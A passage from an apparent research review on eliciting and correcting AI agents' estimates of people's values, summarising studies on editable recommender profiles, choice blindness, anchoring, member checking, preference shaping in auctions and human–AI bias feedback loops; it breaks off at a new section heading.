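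Ten graduate students used both versions to collect articles for reports on two assigned topics, school security and food contamination. With the hidden list, 87% of the articles they selected were relevant, compared with 75% when they could edit the list. The reports they wrote with the editable list also covered fewer of the main events. Students who made more edits tended to get worse recommendations. One student crossed out 15 keywords, and on average only 30% of that student's top 20 recommendations were relevant. For two students who made no edits on the same topic, the figures were 94% and 100%.

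We can't attribute all of that to the edits. The student with 15 deletions already had poor recommendations at the first measurement in that session, and people have more reason to edit when the recommendations are bad. The sample is also tiny. Still, the average difference between the two versions is in the same direction, and it doesn't depend on who chose to edit.

The students may also have had a goal the researchers didn't measure. They complained that the service kept recommending stories they had already seen, and Ahn and colleagues think some edited their keywords to push those stories down. Crossing out "spinach" after reading five articles about contaminated spinach is sensible for someone who wants new stories, but it lowers a score that counts every spinach article as relevant. Our resident could similarly move cost down the ranking because they are tired of questions about bills.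 The agent would take this as a statement about their values, even though they only wanted to change the subject.

Because the topics were assigned, this experiment shows more about how well people can steer a keyword list than about how well they know their own interests. Ahn and colleagues describe an earlier study by Waern in which readers improved poor profiles but usually damaged good ones, and saw the effects only after a delay. They had expected immediate feedback to prevent harmful edits. It did not solve the problem, apparently because the students couldn't tell when their recommendations had got worse. The students rated the editable version slightly higher overall, but the difference was not significant.

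Control can also help. Ahn and colleagues cite an experiment by Koenemann and Belkin in which people searched about 15% better when they could see and change the terms the computer added to their queries. A query describes one immediate need, and the searcher can check the results against it right away. A value ranking is more like the news profile, because it has to work for many later choices that the person isn't thinking about when they edit it.

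### Edits that never reach the output

An agent can also accept and display a correction without changing how it acts. In *Co-Authoring the Self*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2025) studied 1,775 active users of the film site MovieLens over eight weeks. A language model wrote each user a summary of what they had enjoyed recently, what they liked in the long term and what they disliked. Users could rewrite any of it, and their text was added to the model's instructions for the next update.

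Only 216 people, or 12%, edited their summary. They kept nearly two thirds of the sentences about long-term likes but deleted or replaced more than half of those about dislikes. Some of the inferred dislikes were odd. According to one summary, the user generally didn't favour films with Michael J. Fox, Michael Keaton or Michael Moore. Another user wrote "Reality TV is garbage" in place of a sentence about strong female characters.

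Most of these mistakes came from the limits of the ratings rather than from misreading the data. When researchers checked 100 sets of summaries against the groups of film tags behind them, they judged 98% to be faithful. But one user explained that they watched films with other people and rated them afterwards, so the ratings partly reflected someone else's taste. A correction is valuable in such a case because careful reading of the data would not have revealed the problem.

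But the edits did not affect which films MovieLens recommended, because the researchers kept the summaries separate from the recommender. They also did not test whether an edited summary predicted a user's later ratings better than the original. Users who made one edit viewed more than three times as many films as those who made none, after the researchers adjusted for earlier activity. However, the study had no control group, and people who are becoming more interested in films may also be more willing to fix their profile. Editing peaked in the second week and then declined. Sun and colleagues take the decline as a sign that the summaries and the users were converging, but users may have lost interest. An agent that treated the drop in edits as agreement could therefore be badly mistaken.

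Connecting the profile to the recommender doesn't guarantee that edits will work either. *Reproducing Transparent and Scrutable Recommendations* (Mamie and van den Bergh, September 2026) re-examined a 2024 system by Ramos and colleagues. The system turns a person's reviews into a written profile, which a second model uses to predict how the person would rate a film. Ramos and colleagues had presented the profile as something users could edit to change their recommendations.

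Mamie and van den Bergh replaced a profile that favoured romantic comedies with one that favoured crime and mystery thrillers, then had the model predict ratings for 330 films. The predicted ratings rose by 0.07 stars on average, and by nearly the same amount for romance, action and crime. The number of crime films in the top 50 rose from 14 to 15.

A predicted rating of film $i$ for user $u$ can be split into three parts:

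$$\hat y_{ui}=a_u+b_i+c_{ui}$$

Here $a_u$ is how generously the user rates films in general, $b_i$ is how well the film does with everyone, and $c_{ui}$ is how well this film suits this user. Changing $a_u$ raises or lowers every film's predicted rating equally and keeps the films in the same order, so an edit can change the recommendations only through $c_{ui}$. In this system, $c_{ui}$ accounted for 16% of the variation in predicted ratings when the model could read film descriptions, and 4% when it saw only titles. The profile had a large effect on the predicted ratings, but mostly by changing how generous the user seemed.

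The researchers then changed the model's internal representation of the profile directly, rather than through the text. A simple classifier that read this representation had estimated a 6% chance that the profile belonged to a crime fan, and after the change its estimate rose to nearly 100%. But the crime films' average position in the list moved by at most 0.2 places out of 330, so the information was in the model but had almost no effect on the ranking.

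Mamie and van den Bergh trace this to the training data, which covered only films that people had chosen to watch and review. Most people avoid films they expect to hate, so the data contained few mismatches between users and films, and the model could predict ratings well without learning who likes what. The original tests missed the problem because the model only had to rank films that a user had already picked. When the researchers mixed one such film with 99 that the user had never reviewed, the model with descriptions ranked it no better than chance. A standard method that learns from which films people choose ranked it above 81% of the others on average. The researchers suggest training the profile model on the same kind of task.

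The researchers wrote these edits themselves and tested only a few, so the result doesn't measure how well people correct their own profiles. It does show that a correction can fail even when overall accuracy is good. The formula used by Wojtowicz and colleagues avoids this failure because people edit the same weights that it uses to make predictions. An agent that stores its estimate as text and passes it to another model can still fail this way. Our resident could move sustainability to the top, see the new ranking and get the same policy recommendations as before. Designers can check for this before they ask people for corrections, by reversing the values in some test profiles and counting how many recommendations change position.

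## Do people notice when the agent has them wrong?

Participants can correct an agent's mistake only if they notice it. In a series of Swedish experiments, many people failed to notice when researchers showed them the opposite of a survey answer they had given minutes earlier. The experiments didn't test whether people notice errors in an AI agent's estimates, so the results apply to agents only by analogy.

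### Defending answers they never gave

People often fail to notice when they are given something other than what they chose, which psychologists call choice blindness. In the first experiment, participants picked which of two faces they found more attractive, and the experimenter handed them the photograph and asked why they had chosen it. On three of the 15 trials, the experimenter used a card trick to hand them the other face. Participants missed 87% of these swaps at the time, according to *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children*, and some justified their choice with features that only the face they had rejected had.

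Moral views should be harder to swap unnoticed than a mild preference between strangers' faces, which is easy to lose track of. *Lifting the Veil of Morality* (Hall, Johansson and Strandberg, 2012) tested this with 160 people in a park. Participants rated 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree), then read three of their answers aloud and explained them. When they did, two of the three statements had been reversed. A slip of paper with the original wording had stuck to the back of the clipboard and exposed the reversed wording underneath, so someone who had opposed government surveillance of email now appeared to support it.

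Participants caught 47% of the reversals, counting those they mentioned only when the researchers asked afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Their original answers were fairly strong, since the missed reversals moved their positions by an average of 4.4 points on the nine-point scale. Even when participants had chosen an endpoint of the scale, they missed 31% of the reversals. Many then argued for the new position. Three raters read the explanations without knowing the original answers, and by their unanimous judgment 53% of participants had argued against their own view at least once.

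People who said they held strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing. Those who did notice almost never suspected a trick. They assumed they had misread the question or marked the wrong end of the scale. Similarly, if our resident sees "cost first" and disagrees, they may conclude they voted carelessly and change their votes instead of correcting the agent.

Hall and colleagues suggest that the trick may reveal an openness to other positions that people would not otherwise show. They are reluctant to conclude that anyone who misses a reversal had no real attitude in the first place, since that would mean half the population had none on some of the most prominent moral issues of the day.

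### Do later answers follow the mistake?

*False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes* (Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues, 2018) followed people for a week after false feedback. In two experiments, with 140 and 232 participants, people marked how far they agreed with 12 political statements on a scale from 0 to 100. A tablet then showed them four of their answers, two of which it had moved to the other side of the scale. Every screen had a button for changing the answer, and the experimenter pointed it out to anyone who hesitated. Participants corrected about half of the altered answers, and were more likely to do so when they had felt sure of the original.

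Minutes later, participants rated the same statements on paper. Their ratings moved about 21 points further towards altered answers they had accepted than towards those they had corrected. A week later, the difference was still 13 or 14 points.

This comparison may overstate the effect, because people may accept false answers mainly where they didn't hold their views firmly. Comparing altered answers with untouched ones is fairer, because the answers to alter were chosen at random. Altered answers moved 12 to 13 points more than untouched ones within minutes, and 5 to 7 points more after a week. These averages include the half that participants corrected, so the effect of accepting a false answer must have been larger.

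Half the participants only had to state the position on the screen, while the other half also had to explain it. When Strandberg and colleagues pooled the two experiments, they found that explaining an accepted answer added about 10 points to the immediate shift. An agent that asks "why does this matter so much to you?" about a value it has wrongly inferred could therefore make its mistake harder to correct.

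Correcting an altered answer may not remove its influence completely. In the second experiment, among participants who had to explain their answers, those who spent longer on an altered answer before correcting it moved further towards it afterwards. They could also have hesitated just because their views were less settled.

Other researchers have reproduced the blindness more reliably than the lasting change. In *Self-delivered misinformation*, 54 people watched a film of a kidnapping and answered questions about it. When they failed to notice that the researchers had altered an answer, their later answer moved in the altered direction 68% of the time. They changed only 19% of their unaltered answers. Taya, Gupta and colleagues (2014) studied choices between faces in *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*. They found a short-term shift but, as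 Strandberg and colleagues report, none a week later. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, but it claims only that this happened "at least momentarily".

Hall, Strandberg and colleagues (2013), in *How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, altered Swedish voters' survey answers so that their scores put them in the opposite political camp, and some voters' intentions shifted. The clearest failure to replicate comes from Argentina, where Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*, adapted the experiment before the 2015 presidential election. They tested 56 people face to face and another 3,106 online.

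| Study | Altered answers | Reversals missed | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hall and colleagues | Moral questions, Sweden | 53% | Not measured |
| Hall and colleagues | Election issues, Sweden | At least 78% | Some voting intentions shifted |
| Strandberg and colleagues, both experiments | Political issues, Sweden | 50–52% | Attitudes shifted, less so after a week |
| Rieznik and colleagues, face to face | Election issues, Argentina | 60% | Nobody switched candidate |
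| Rieznik and colleagues, online | Election issues, Argentina | 55% | No significant change in votes |

Online, 5% of participants changed their voting intention after learning that their answers supposedly favoured the other candidate, compared with 3.9% of a control group with unaltered answers. People interviewed face to face had accepted false versions of particular answers but still rejected the conclusion, saying that they felt too strongly about the other party or that the questions had missed what they cared about. Our resident might similarly accept a wrong label on one reason but object when the final ranking puts cost first. If so, an agent that showed only the labels would miss the objection.

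Rieznik and colleagues also found that people felt less confident in altered answers, including those they did not ask to change. The researchers call this unconscious detection. A simpler explanation for part of the effect may be that people miss alterations mainly on questions they were already unsure about. Even so, an agent could ask participants how sure they are about each part of an estimate, which might reveal mistakes they would miss if asked only "is this right?"

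It is hard to say whether people would notice more or fewer mistakes with an agent. They might notice more because an agent's estimate is openly a guess, whereas participants in these experiments thought they were looking at a record of their own answers, which they had good reason to trust. But an agent's mistakes are also likely to be less obvious than a reversed answer. It is more likely to rank tradition two places too high, and someone who misses a reversal could easily miss that.

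### The pull of a displayed estimate

Participants who notice that an estimate is off may still correct it too little because of anchoring, the pull of a displayed number or description on the answer a person then gives. In *Is Seeing Believing?*, Cosley, Lam and colleagues (2003) asked MovieLens users to re-rate films. When the site displayed a predicted rating that was too high or too low, users' new ratings shifted towards it. Users were also less satisfied with the distorted predictions, so they seem to have sensed that something was wrong.

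Forgetting can't explain all of this. In *Do Recommender Systems Manipulate Consumer Preferences?* (Adomavicius, Bockstedt and colleagues, 2013), people rated television programmes immediately after watching them, and a further experiment used jokes. False predictions still shifted the ratings towards the predicted values, and larger distortions produced larger shifts. The effect was weaker when the researchers described the system as still in testing, which is mildly encouraging for agents that present their estimates as tentative.

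Letting people edit a profile can also give them false confidence in the system. In *Hypothetical Recommendation*, Schaffer, Höllerer and O'Donovan (2015) studied 129 people who changed their profiles in a recommender system. Editing made the recommendations seem more accurate and the system more trustworthy, whether or not the recommendations had improved. But people got better at finding and removing the entries behind poor recommendations when they could see the effect of each change immediately. A resident rarely gets such quick feedback on a value ranking, because its effects may not appear until they face another decision.

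A simple model shows how anchoring could affect corrections. It is an illustration, and nobody has fitted it to data on values. Let $v$ be the participant's true value, $\varepsilon$ the random noise in their answer, $d$ the displayed estimate and $a$ the strength of the pull. The participant reports

$$r=(1-a)(v+\varepsilon)+a\,d$$

Suppose our resident's true weight on sustainability is 0.30 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the agent displays 0.60. If $a$ is 0.4, the resident's report will average $0.6\times0.30+0.4\times0.60=0.42$. The correction removes more than half of the error, but the new estimate is still 0.12 too high. If the agent treats the correction as final, it will keep that error.

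Seeing the estimate can still help, because a report that leans on the display contains less of the participant's own noise. Let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the noise and $b=d-v$ the agent's error. The average squared error of a blind answer is $\sigma^2$. After the participant has seen the estimate, the figure is $(1-a)^2\sigma^2+a^2b^2$. This is smaller when

$$|b|<\sigma\sqrt{\frac{2-a}{a}}$$

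When $a$ is 0.4, the square root equals 2, so the display makes an individual report more accurate only if the agent's error is less than twice the standard deviation of the noise. When the pull is stronger, with $a$ at 0.8, the limit falls to about 1.2 times the standard deviation.

Averaging changes the result. Suppose $\sigma$ is 0.20, and the agent makes the same mistake about 100 residents because it misreads a phrase they all use:

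| When residents answer | Typical error for one resident | Typical error for the average of 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Before seeing the estimate | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| After seeing the estimate | 0.17 | 0.12 |

After residents see the agent's estimate, their individual reports are slightly more accurate, but the group average is six times less accurate. This is because averaging the reports cancels out the residents' individual noise but not the error they share.

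Researchers could estimate $a$ by randomly varying the displayed estimate. If similar residents report 0.42 on average after seeing 0.60, and 0.34 after seeing 0.40, a difference of 0.20 in the displayed estimate has moved reports by 0.08, so $a$ is 0.4. They could then use $a$ to correct the reports. But they would have to show some people estimates they know to be wrong, and the pull probably differs between people and between values.

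### When people review a model's labels

Anchoring also makes an agent look more accurate than it is. In the example, the gap between the display and the resident's report shrinks from 0.30 to 0.18, though the agent's estimate is no better. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) found this effect in an experiment in which 410 people labelled the themes in quotes from community conversations. The main results come from 200 quotes about health and vaccination in New York, with themes that included mistrust and the influence of family.

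Five people labelled each quote, and a label counted if at least three of them chose it. When people worked without suggestions, their labels included 40% of those proposed by GPT-4, by then an older model. When they could see GPT-4's proposals and accept or ignore them, the share rose to between 81% and 87%. Grading GPT-4 against the reviewed labels would have raised its average score from 0.47 to 0.79 out of 1 with no change to the model.

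The suggestions also changed what the data seemed to show about the speakers. People found 19 quotes in which someone had based a vaccine decision on data when they had the suggestions, compared with four when they didn't.

People who saw suggestions were apparently still paying attention. They took no less time per quote than people without suggestions and failed basic comprehension questions about as often. They also felt more confident in their answers. Telling them that the suggestions came from AI didn't notably change how helpful they found them. However, all five people agreed with 38% of GPT-4's labels when the interface had already highlighted them, compared with 8% when they saw no suggestions. A designer who fills in the agent's interpretation by default will probably get more agreement than one who leaves the choice open.

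Schroeder and colleagues note that the labels people chose without suggestions weren't necessarily right. The themes are open to interpretation, and people working alone often disagreed. The suggestions may also have taught some participants how to do the task. Participants were labelling strangers' words, whereas our resident knows what "pay for themselves" was supposed to mean. That should make a wrong label easier to reject, but the experiment didn't measure how much easier.

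### Twenty people judge an account of their values

Yun and colleagues came closer to the resident's situation by having their 20 participants judge an account of their own values. Participants filled in the PVQ-RR before they saw anything the model had inferred from their chats. In an interview, they then compared two unlabelled charts, one based on their own answers and the other on the model's predictions of those answers. Fifteen said the chart of their own answers represented them better, and five preferred the model's.

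So most people could pick out their own profile when they saw an alternative beside it and had no explanation to sway them. This doesn't prove that the questionnaire was more accurate, since participants may have recognised their earlier answers. Some of the five had sensible reasons for preferring the model's chart. One realised that she had misread questions about leadership, and another said she tended to choose answers in the middle of the scale.

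The participants then read the model's reasoning about each item. One man had rated the importance of a secure and stable country 5 out of 6 without seeing the model's prediction. The model had predicted 2 because he had never brought the subject up. After reading its explanation, he said, "Wait, this one is really true. I just don't think about it." The model had wrongly treated his silence as indifference, but its fluent explanation was enough to make him doubt his own answer. Without his earlier rating, his agreement would have looked like confirmation that the model was right.

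Others disagreed with the model. One participant rejected a high score for wanting power over people, which the model had based partly on how he liked to provoke reactions from the chatbot. Another laughed when the model used a cheap kebab lunch as evidence that wealth didn't matter to him. Evidence this weak is easy to dismiss, but an explanation is more likely to mislead someone when it is plausible and concerns something they rarely think about.

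In some cases people may have learned something from the model's explanation. A woman who had rated herself 5 for caring about nature accepted the model's 2 as fair because she did little to protect it. Whether the 2 is more accurate depends on what is being estimated. It may describe her current dispositions better, but her reflective values could still include caring about nature.

By the end, 13 of the 20 participants agreed that AI can understand human values. At least eight of those 13 must have preferred their own chart to the model's, since only five people chose the model's. People can therefore think well of an agent in general even when they think a questionnaire described them better. A designer who asks only whether participants trust the agent would miss this.

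### What people want to correct

People object to estimates for reasons besides inaccuracy. Monteiro, Sanna and colleagues (2026), in *When Are LLM Inferences Acceptable?*, built a tool that showed 18 regular ChatGPT users what a language model could infer from their past conversations. Nearly all of them rated 12 inferences, six they picked and six the tool selected as especially sensitive.

Participants rated 77% of the 215 inferences as accurate, but some of those ratings may be mistaken, since people who can miss a reversed moral opinion can presumably also miss a wrong inference. The 215 inferences also weren't typical of everything the model inferred.

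Many of the mistakes participants caught were concrete. The tool gave one person someone else's name. Another person had pasted a job advert into the chat, and the tool treated details from it as facts about them. It also inferred a habit from a single request, and an interest in acting from a brainstorm for a business class. Participants could check each of these inferences against something they remembered, such as their own name or the fact that they had asked only once. A claim like "you value security more than tradition" gives people much less to check.

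Links to the original messages helped participants decide what to correct. The man who was talked out of his answer was instead reading the model's argument for its conclusion. An agent could show our resident the sentence about payback times that led it to infer "sustainability", without arguing for that reading.

Participants felt uncomfortable about 22 inferences that they considered inaccurate, but also about 15 that they considered accurate. One person felt that an inference about legal records and gender identity violated their privacy, given the political climate. Participants considered another 23 inferences accurate but not worth the system having. In some of these cases, they saw ChatGPT as a work tool and didn't want it to draw conclusions about their family.

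Monteiro and colleagues conclude that people need controls to correct or retract a false inference, restrict who can use a private one, and let a temporary one expire. An agent with a single "wrong" button could not tell these requests apart. Suppose it correctly infers that our resident cares about the bill because they are in debt. The resident may press the button to keep the debt out of a council report, and the agent will then wrongly conclude that cost matters less to them.

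### What interviewers have learned from checking

Qualitative researchers faced this problem long before AI agents did. In a procedure called member checking, they return a transcript, summary or interpretation to the people they interviewed and ask whether it is right. Yvonna Lincoln and Egon Guba considered it the most important technique for making an account credible (*Naturalistic Inquiry*, 1985). Interviewees can fix factual errors, dispute an interpretation of their words and add things they forgot to say. Checking also gives them some control over how researchers portray them, which is a reason to do it even if the findings stay the same.

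The evidence that member checks improve findings is weak. For *Interviewee Transcript Review* (2009), Hagens, Dobrow and Chafe sent 51 interviewees their transcripts and concluded that the review added little to accuracy. Some interviewees removed material that the researchers had found valuable. In *Feedback from Research Participants* (2017), David Thomas reviewed the wider literature and found little evidence that member checks improve findings, though he considered them useful for some purposes, such as getting approval to quote someone.

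An agent can't conclude from a few edits that its estimate was mostly right. On MovieLens, 12% of users edited a summary of their tastes, but the others may have left errors alone. Strandberg and colleagues' participants corrected only half of the answers that the tablet had moved across the scale, even though these errors were blatant.

Critics of member checking also argue that interviewees may approve an account out of politeness or because they assume the researcher knows best. Interviewees may have changed their minds since the interview, or regret being so frank. And an interpretation based on thirty interviews may be sound even if no single interviewee recognises themselves in it. For these reasons, some researchers treat the response as further data rather than as proof that the account is right or wrong. They keep the original interview and ask why the person now sees things differently.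 An agent could treat a correction the same way.

Member checking usually comes after the interview, when a misleading summary can no longer affect the answers. An agent that shows people its estimate between questions could mislead them before they answer the rest.

### Asking for a blind answer first

An agent can regain some of it by asking for the participant's view before showing its own. Yun and colleagues recommend prompts such as "tell me what you think first" because they worry that people will defer to a fluent explanation. Our resident would say how much cost and sustainability matter to them, and the agent would store the answer before showing its estimate.

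The displayed estimate can't anchor an answer that the resident has already given. In the illustration, the agent would record an average of 0.30 instead of 0.42. The agent also no longer has to rely on the resident to notice a mistake, because it can compare the resident's answer with its own estimate. The man who had given national security a 5 agreed with the model when he read its explanation, but the researchers could still see that his answer was three points away from the model's prediction.

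Blind answers also contain errors. Someone who misreads a question will do so whether or not an agent is watching, and a single blind answer has no others to average out its noise. A conflict between the two accounts gives the agent something to ask about, but doesn't show which account is wrong.

Answering blind doesn't protect participants from being influenced by what they see next. Everyone in the choice blindness experiments had answered blind, but they still accepted about half of the reversals or more, because the researchers had altered the record and participants couldn't compare it with their original answers. The agent should therefore display the resident's stored answer, exactly as given, next to its estimate and ask what explains the difference.

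The agent would also need to collect blind answers about every value it wants to check before it displays any part of the estimate. Once the resident has read "you put cost first", their next answer about fairness or security is no longer fully blind. Collecting the answers first needn't take long, since even the full PVQ-RR takes only a few minutes.

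## Does the exchange change the values being measured?

If a participant's later answer differs from their stored blind answer, the agent can't tell whether their values changed or only their answer. Suppose our resident gives sustainability a weight of 0.30 before seeing the estimate and 0.45 half an hour later. They may care about sustainability as much as before and give a higher number only because the agent displayed a higher one. Or they may now care about it more, and that change might last a few hours or for years.

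### Wrong reports and real changes

In the anchoring example, the resident's true weight stayed at 0.30, but seeing 0.60 displayed raised their reported weight to 0.42. If the agent displayed 0.60 ten times, the reports would still average 0.42. Without the display, they would go back to averaging 0.30.

If the display changes what the resident wants, the effect builds up, because each round starts where the last one ended. Tufano (2008), in *Are 'True' Preferences Revealed in Repeated Markets?*, uses a simple formula for people who adjust their bids towards the last price they saw. Applied to our resident, with $w_t$ as their weight after round $t$, $d$ as the displayed estimate and $s$ as the strength of the effect, it becomes

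$$w_t = w_{t-1} + s\,(d - w_{t-1})$$

When $s$ is 0.2, five displays of 0.60 move the resident's weight from 0.30 to 0.50, and further displays would bring it close to 0.60. The formula does not lower the weight when the display disappears.

Researchers could tell these cases apart by asking the resident to vote again without the agent:

| What happened | Private vote just after the session | Private vote a month later |
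|---|---|---|
| The resident misreported unchanged values | As before | As before |
| Their values shifted briefly | Changed | As before |
| Their values changed for good | Changed | Changed |

The first two rows are hard to tell apart in practice. A resident who misreported their values may vote to match what they said, which looks like a brief shift. People's answers also change even without an agent, as the kidney experiment showed, so researchers would need a comparison group that never saw an estimate.

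### Ten minutes with a neutral chatbot

The best evidence on brief shifts comes from *Deflecting the Value Compass* (Rahman, Sadek and Desai, 2026). The researchers asked 200 US adults to advise people facing three real dilemmas from an online forum, each involving a conflict between personal interests and obligations to others. One person was deciding whether to take a better job in another city, but their partner liked where they lived. Another was an 18-year-old who wanted to be a personal trainer and whose stepfather wanted him to study law. The third was a young man about to move out of a home where he paid half the rent and cared for a younger sibling.

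After writing advice on each dilemma, participants rated 19 portraits from the PVQ-RR, one for each of Schwartz's values. They saw different portraits each time, so they couldn't repeat their earlier ratings.

The groups followed different procedures only on the second dilemma. Before writing their advice, 150 people discussed the dilemma with ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini for up to ten minutes. The researchers told the models to act as thinking partners and never to advocate values, recommend an action or settle the question. The other 50 people, the control group, read a fixed AI-written text that restated the considerations already in the dilemma.

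The main outcome was personal focus. If $O$, $E$, $C$ and $T$ are a person's average ratings for openness to change, self-enhancement, conservation and self-transcendence, it is

$$\frac{4O+3E}{7}-\frac{5C+5T}{10}$$

Someone who rates the personal values 4.0 on average and the social values 4.4 has a personal focus score of −0.4, which is about where all the groups began. After the conversations, personal focus had risen 0.43 points more than in the control group for people who talked with ChatGPT, 0.38 for Claude and 0.31 for Gemini. These are shifts of 0.51, 0.46 and 0.37 standard deviations, enough to move someone from the middle of the group to between the 64th and 69th percentile. Most of the increase came from self-enhancement, which covers achievement and power. Ratings of concern for others hardly fell.

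By the third dilemma, which everyone handled without AI, the differences from the control group had shrunk to between −0.06 and 0.08 points, and none was significant. However, the chat groups had not fully returned to their starting point. Their average movement around Schwartz's circle was 0.36 to 0.41 points just after the conversations and still 0.22 to 0.24 after the third dilemma. The control group had also moved by then, by 0.17 points in a somewhat different direction, so much of the remaining movement may come from repeating the task. Each comparison with the control group has a margin of error of roughly a quarter of a point, so a small lasting effect could have gone undetected.

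The models displayed no estimate and took no corrections, so the experiment tested only the effect of conversation. It didn't fully isolate that effect, because people who chatted spent nearly four minutes longer on the second dilemma than people who read the text, and the extra thinking time might account for some of the shift. Rahman and colleagues suspect that the models passed on a Western, individualist leaning that other researchers have found in their output. That would explain why all three models moved people in the same direction, but they didn't test it.

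A shift that fades within minutes can still matter. If our resident discusses the energy options with an agent and votes straight afterwards, the council will record a vote cast during the shift. An agent that fills in the resident's profile at that moment will likewise record the temporary shift as part of the resident's values. Rahman and colleagues suggest measuring values before the conversation, or again after a delay. Asking participants what they thought of the agent is unlikely to reveal who shifted, because their ratings of the models' quality, likeability and trustworthiness did not significantly predict this.

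The effects of other interventions have lasted longer. Rahman and colleagues describe a study by Teng and colleagues in which five-minute chats with a bot instructed to change people's moral judgments shifted those judgments for two weeks, while neutral chats had no effect. They also cite a 30-minute exercise meant to strengthen people's concern for others, whose effect was still detectable four weeks later. An agent that displays "you value sustainability" and asks for a correction falls somewhere between these interventions and the neutral chats, because it names a value and gets the participant to think about it but doesn't argue for it. Nobody appears to have measured how long its effect would last.

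### What prices do to preferences

Economists have studied a related problem in repeated auctions, where people see a price after every round and then bid again. People usually demand more to sell something than they would pay to buy it, and the gap tends to shrink with repetition. In *Do anomalies disappear in repeated markets?* (2003), Graham Loomes, Chris Starmer and Robert Sugden compared two explanations for why it shrinks. The first, from Plott, is that people are learning what the item is worth to them. The second, called shaping, is that people's valuations move towards the prices they have seen, even though those prices contain no useful information.

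Shaping can look very much like learning. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid, so the announced price is higher than most bids. If people then adjust their bids towards that price, bids rise. When people are selling, the price is the second-lowest amount anyone asked for, so the same adjustment lowers asking prices. The gap between bids and asking prices closes even though nobody has learned anything about their own preferences.

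Jack Knetsch, Fang-Fang Tang and Richard Thaler separated the two explanations with ten-person auctions for coffee mugs. *Preference Reversals and Disparities between Willingness to Pay and Willingness to Accept* (Loomes, Starmer and Sugden, 2007) reports that bids rose and asking prices fell in the second-price auctions. In the ninth-price auctions, where buyers saw a low price and sellers a high one, bids fell and asking prices rose. If people had been discovering a stable value for a mug, the auction rule should not have changed the direction in which their bids and asking prices moved. Loomes, Starmer and Sugden also found shaping in their 2003 experiment with lotteries.

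If Plott is right, similar people who start with different cues should settle on the same values, given enough practice. Isoni, Brooks and colleagues (2016) tested this with 204 students in *Do markets reveal preferences or shape them?* Each student owned a lottery ticket that had a 5% chance of paying £50 and otherwise paid £1, an average payout of £3.45. Before the first auction, students predicted the price in another group by choosing from a list of ranges. One list started at "£20 or more" and had £10 to £14.90 in the middle. The other started at £1 to £2 and had £3.10 to £4 in the middle.

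The median student then valued the ticket at £10.05 after seeing the high list and £5.40 after seeing the low one. Over eight rounds, the average market price fell from £10.19 to £6.33 in the high-list group and from £6.90 to £4.38 in the low-list group. Practice narrowed the gap by about two fifths. The researchers estimated by extrapolation that a gap of about £1.60 would remain after more rounds, though that result was only marginally significant.

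Some of this movement may have been students correcting real mistakes. Someone who values the ticket at £5 but asks for £8 will miss a sale at £6, and may ask for less next time. That takes them closer to both their true value and the price, so it can look like shaping. Isoni and colleagues therefore set up other markets in which most mistakes cost nothing. Owners of a poor ticket, worth £3.40 on average, traded alongside owners of better ones, and the price always fell between £7 and £9. Owners of the poor ticket could sell at a good profit almost whatever they asked, so they had no costly mistakes to correct, but their valuations still moved towards the price. Later rounds in which mistakes did cost money sometimes weakened the effect but didn't eliminate it. Isoni and colleagues conclude that people have some kind of underlying preferences, which irrelevant cues can shift.

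Shaping can also happen without anyone planting a cue. Tufano randomly assigned 200 people to 32 separate markets and asked how much they would need to be paid to drink 60 millilitres of vinegar mixed with a soft drink. Differences between markets explained 17% of the variation in bids in the first round and 57% by the sixth, because each market had settled around its own price. Similarly, an agent could lead two residents with the same values to different rankings if its first guesses about them happened to differ.

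The evidence is mixed. Tufano mentions an experiment that found no significant shaping. Loomes and colleagues describe another, in which people bought sandwiches with different risks of food poisoning. The effect was small and disappeared when people had fuller information about what they were buying. So a resident who understands the energy policies well may be harder to influence.

But Loomes and colleagues also cast doubt on the experiments that reduced preference reversals by penalising inconsistency. Outside the laboratory, they note, people usually face such penalties only in confidence tricks. In their own markets, which had no such penalty, repetition narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices but did not reduce preference reversals. Without a penalty, the exchange may shape a resident's answers without making them much more consistent.

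### How a small bias can grow

A market price summarises other traders' bids. An agent's estimate may come from a model trained on other people's answers, and training can amplify a slight bias in those answers. For example, in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, Glickman and Sharot (2024) showed 50 people sets of 12 faces for half a second and asked whether each set was more sad or more happy on average. Half the sets were more sad, but people chose "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 judgments chose it 65% of the time for new sets.

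Fifty new people then judged 300 sets, saw the classifier's verdict after each answer and could change their minds. They started out unbiased, choosing "more sad" 49.9% of the time, but by the last block they chose it 61% of the time. The 61% counts only answers given before they saw the verdict on the same set, so they had picked up the bias rather than copied individual verdicts. A participant who answers each question before the agent does could pick up the agent's bias in the same way, by seeing its answers to earlier questions.

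People who saw other people's judgments instead showed no significant increase in bias. When the researchers presented the classifier as a person, participants reached only 55%. Both the bias in the verdicts and participants' belief that an AI system made them seem to have mattered.

The classifier exaggerated the bias because its training data were noisy. Glickman and Sharot trained one version on accurate labels after switching 3% of them to "more sad", and its bias was also 3%. They trained another on random labels, 53% of which were "more sad", and it classified every case as "more sad". A model that can't tell the cases apart makes the fewest errors by always choosing the more common label.

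Labels for values can be very noisy. Dobrinoiu and colleagues' five labellers agreed barely more often than chance. If such labels are slightly biased towards cost, a classifier trained on them might assign cost to almost every reason. Liscio and colleagues' method learns from residents' replies, so residents who didn't correct those labels would add training data with the same bias. This is an extrapolation from a small image classifier, and a current language model that understands the reasons well would have less need to guess. Still, the bias would come from the residents as a group, so no individual correction would reveal it.

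Feedback from an accurate system had the opposite effect. In a second task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right. Their average error fell from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points while they worked with an algorithm that was always correct. They recognised its influence but underestimated the influence of a biased algorithm, which had changed their answers just as much. Glickman and Sharot didn't test whether either effect lasted. They could tell learning from contamination because they knew the right answer, but nobody knows the right answer to whether fairness matters more than security.

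### Repairing a mistake or giving in

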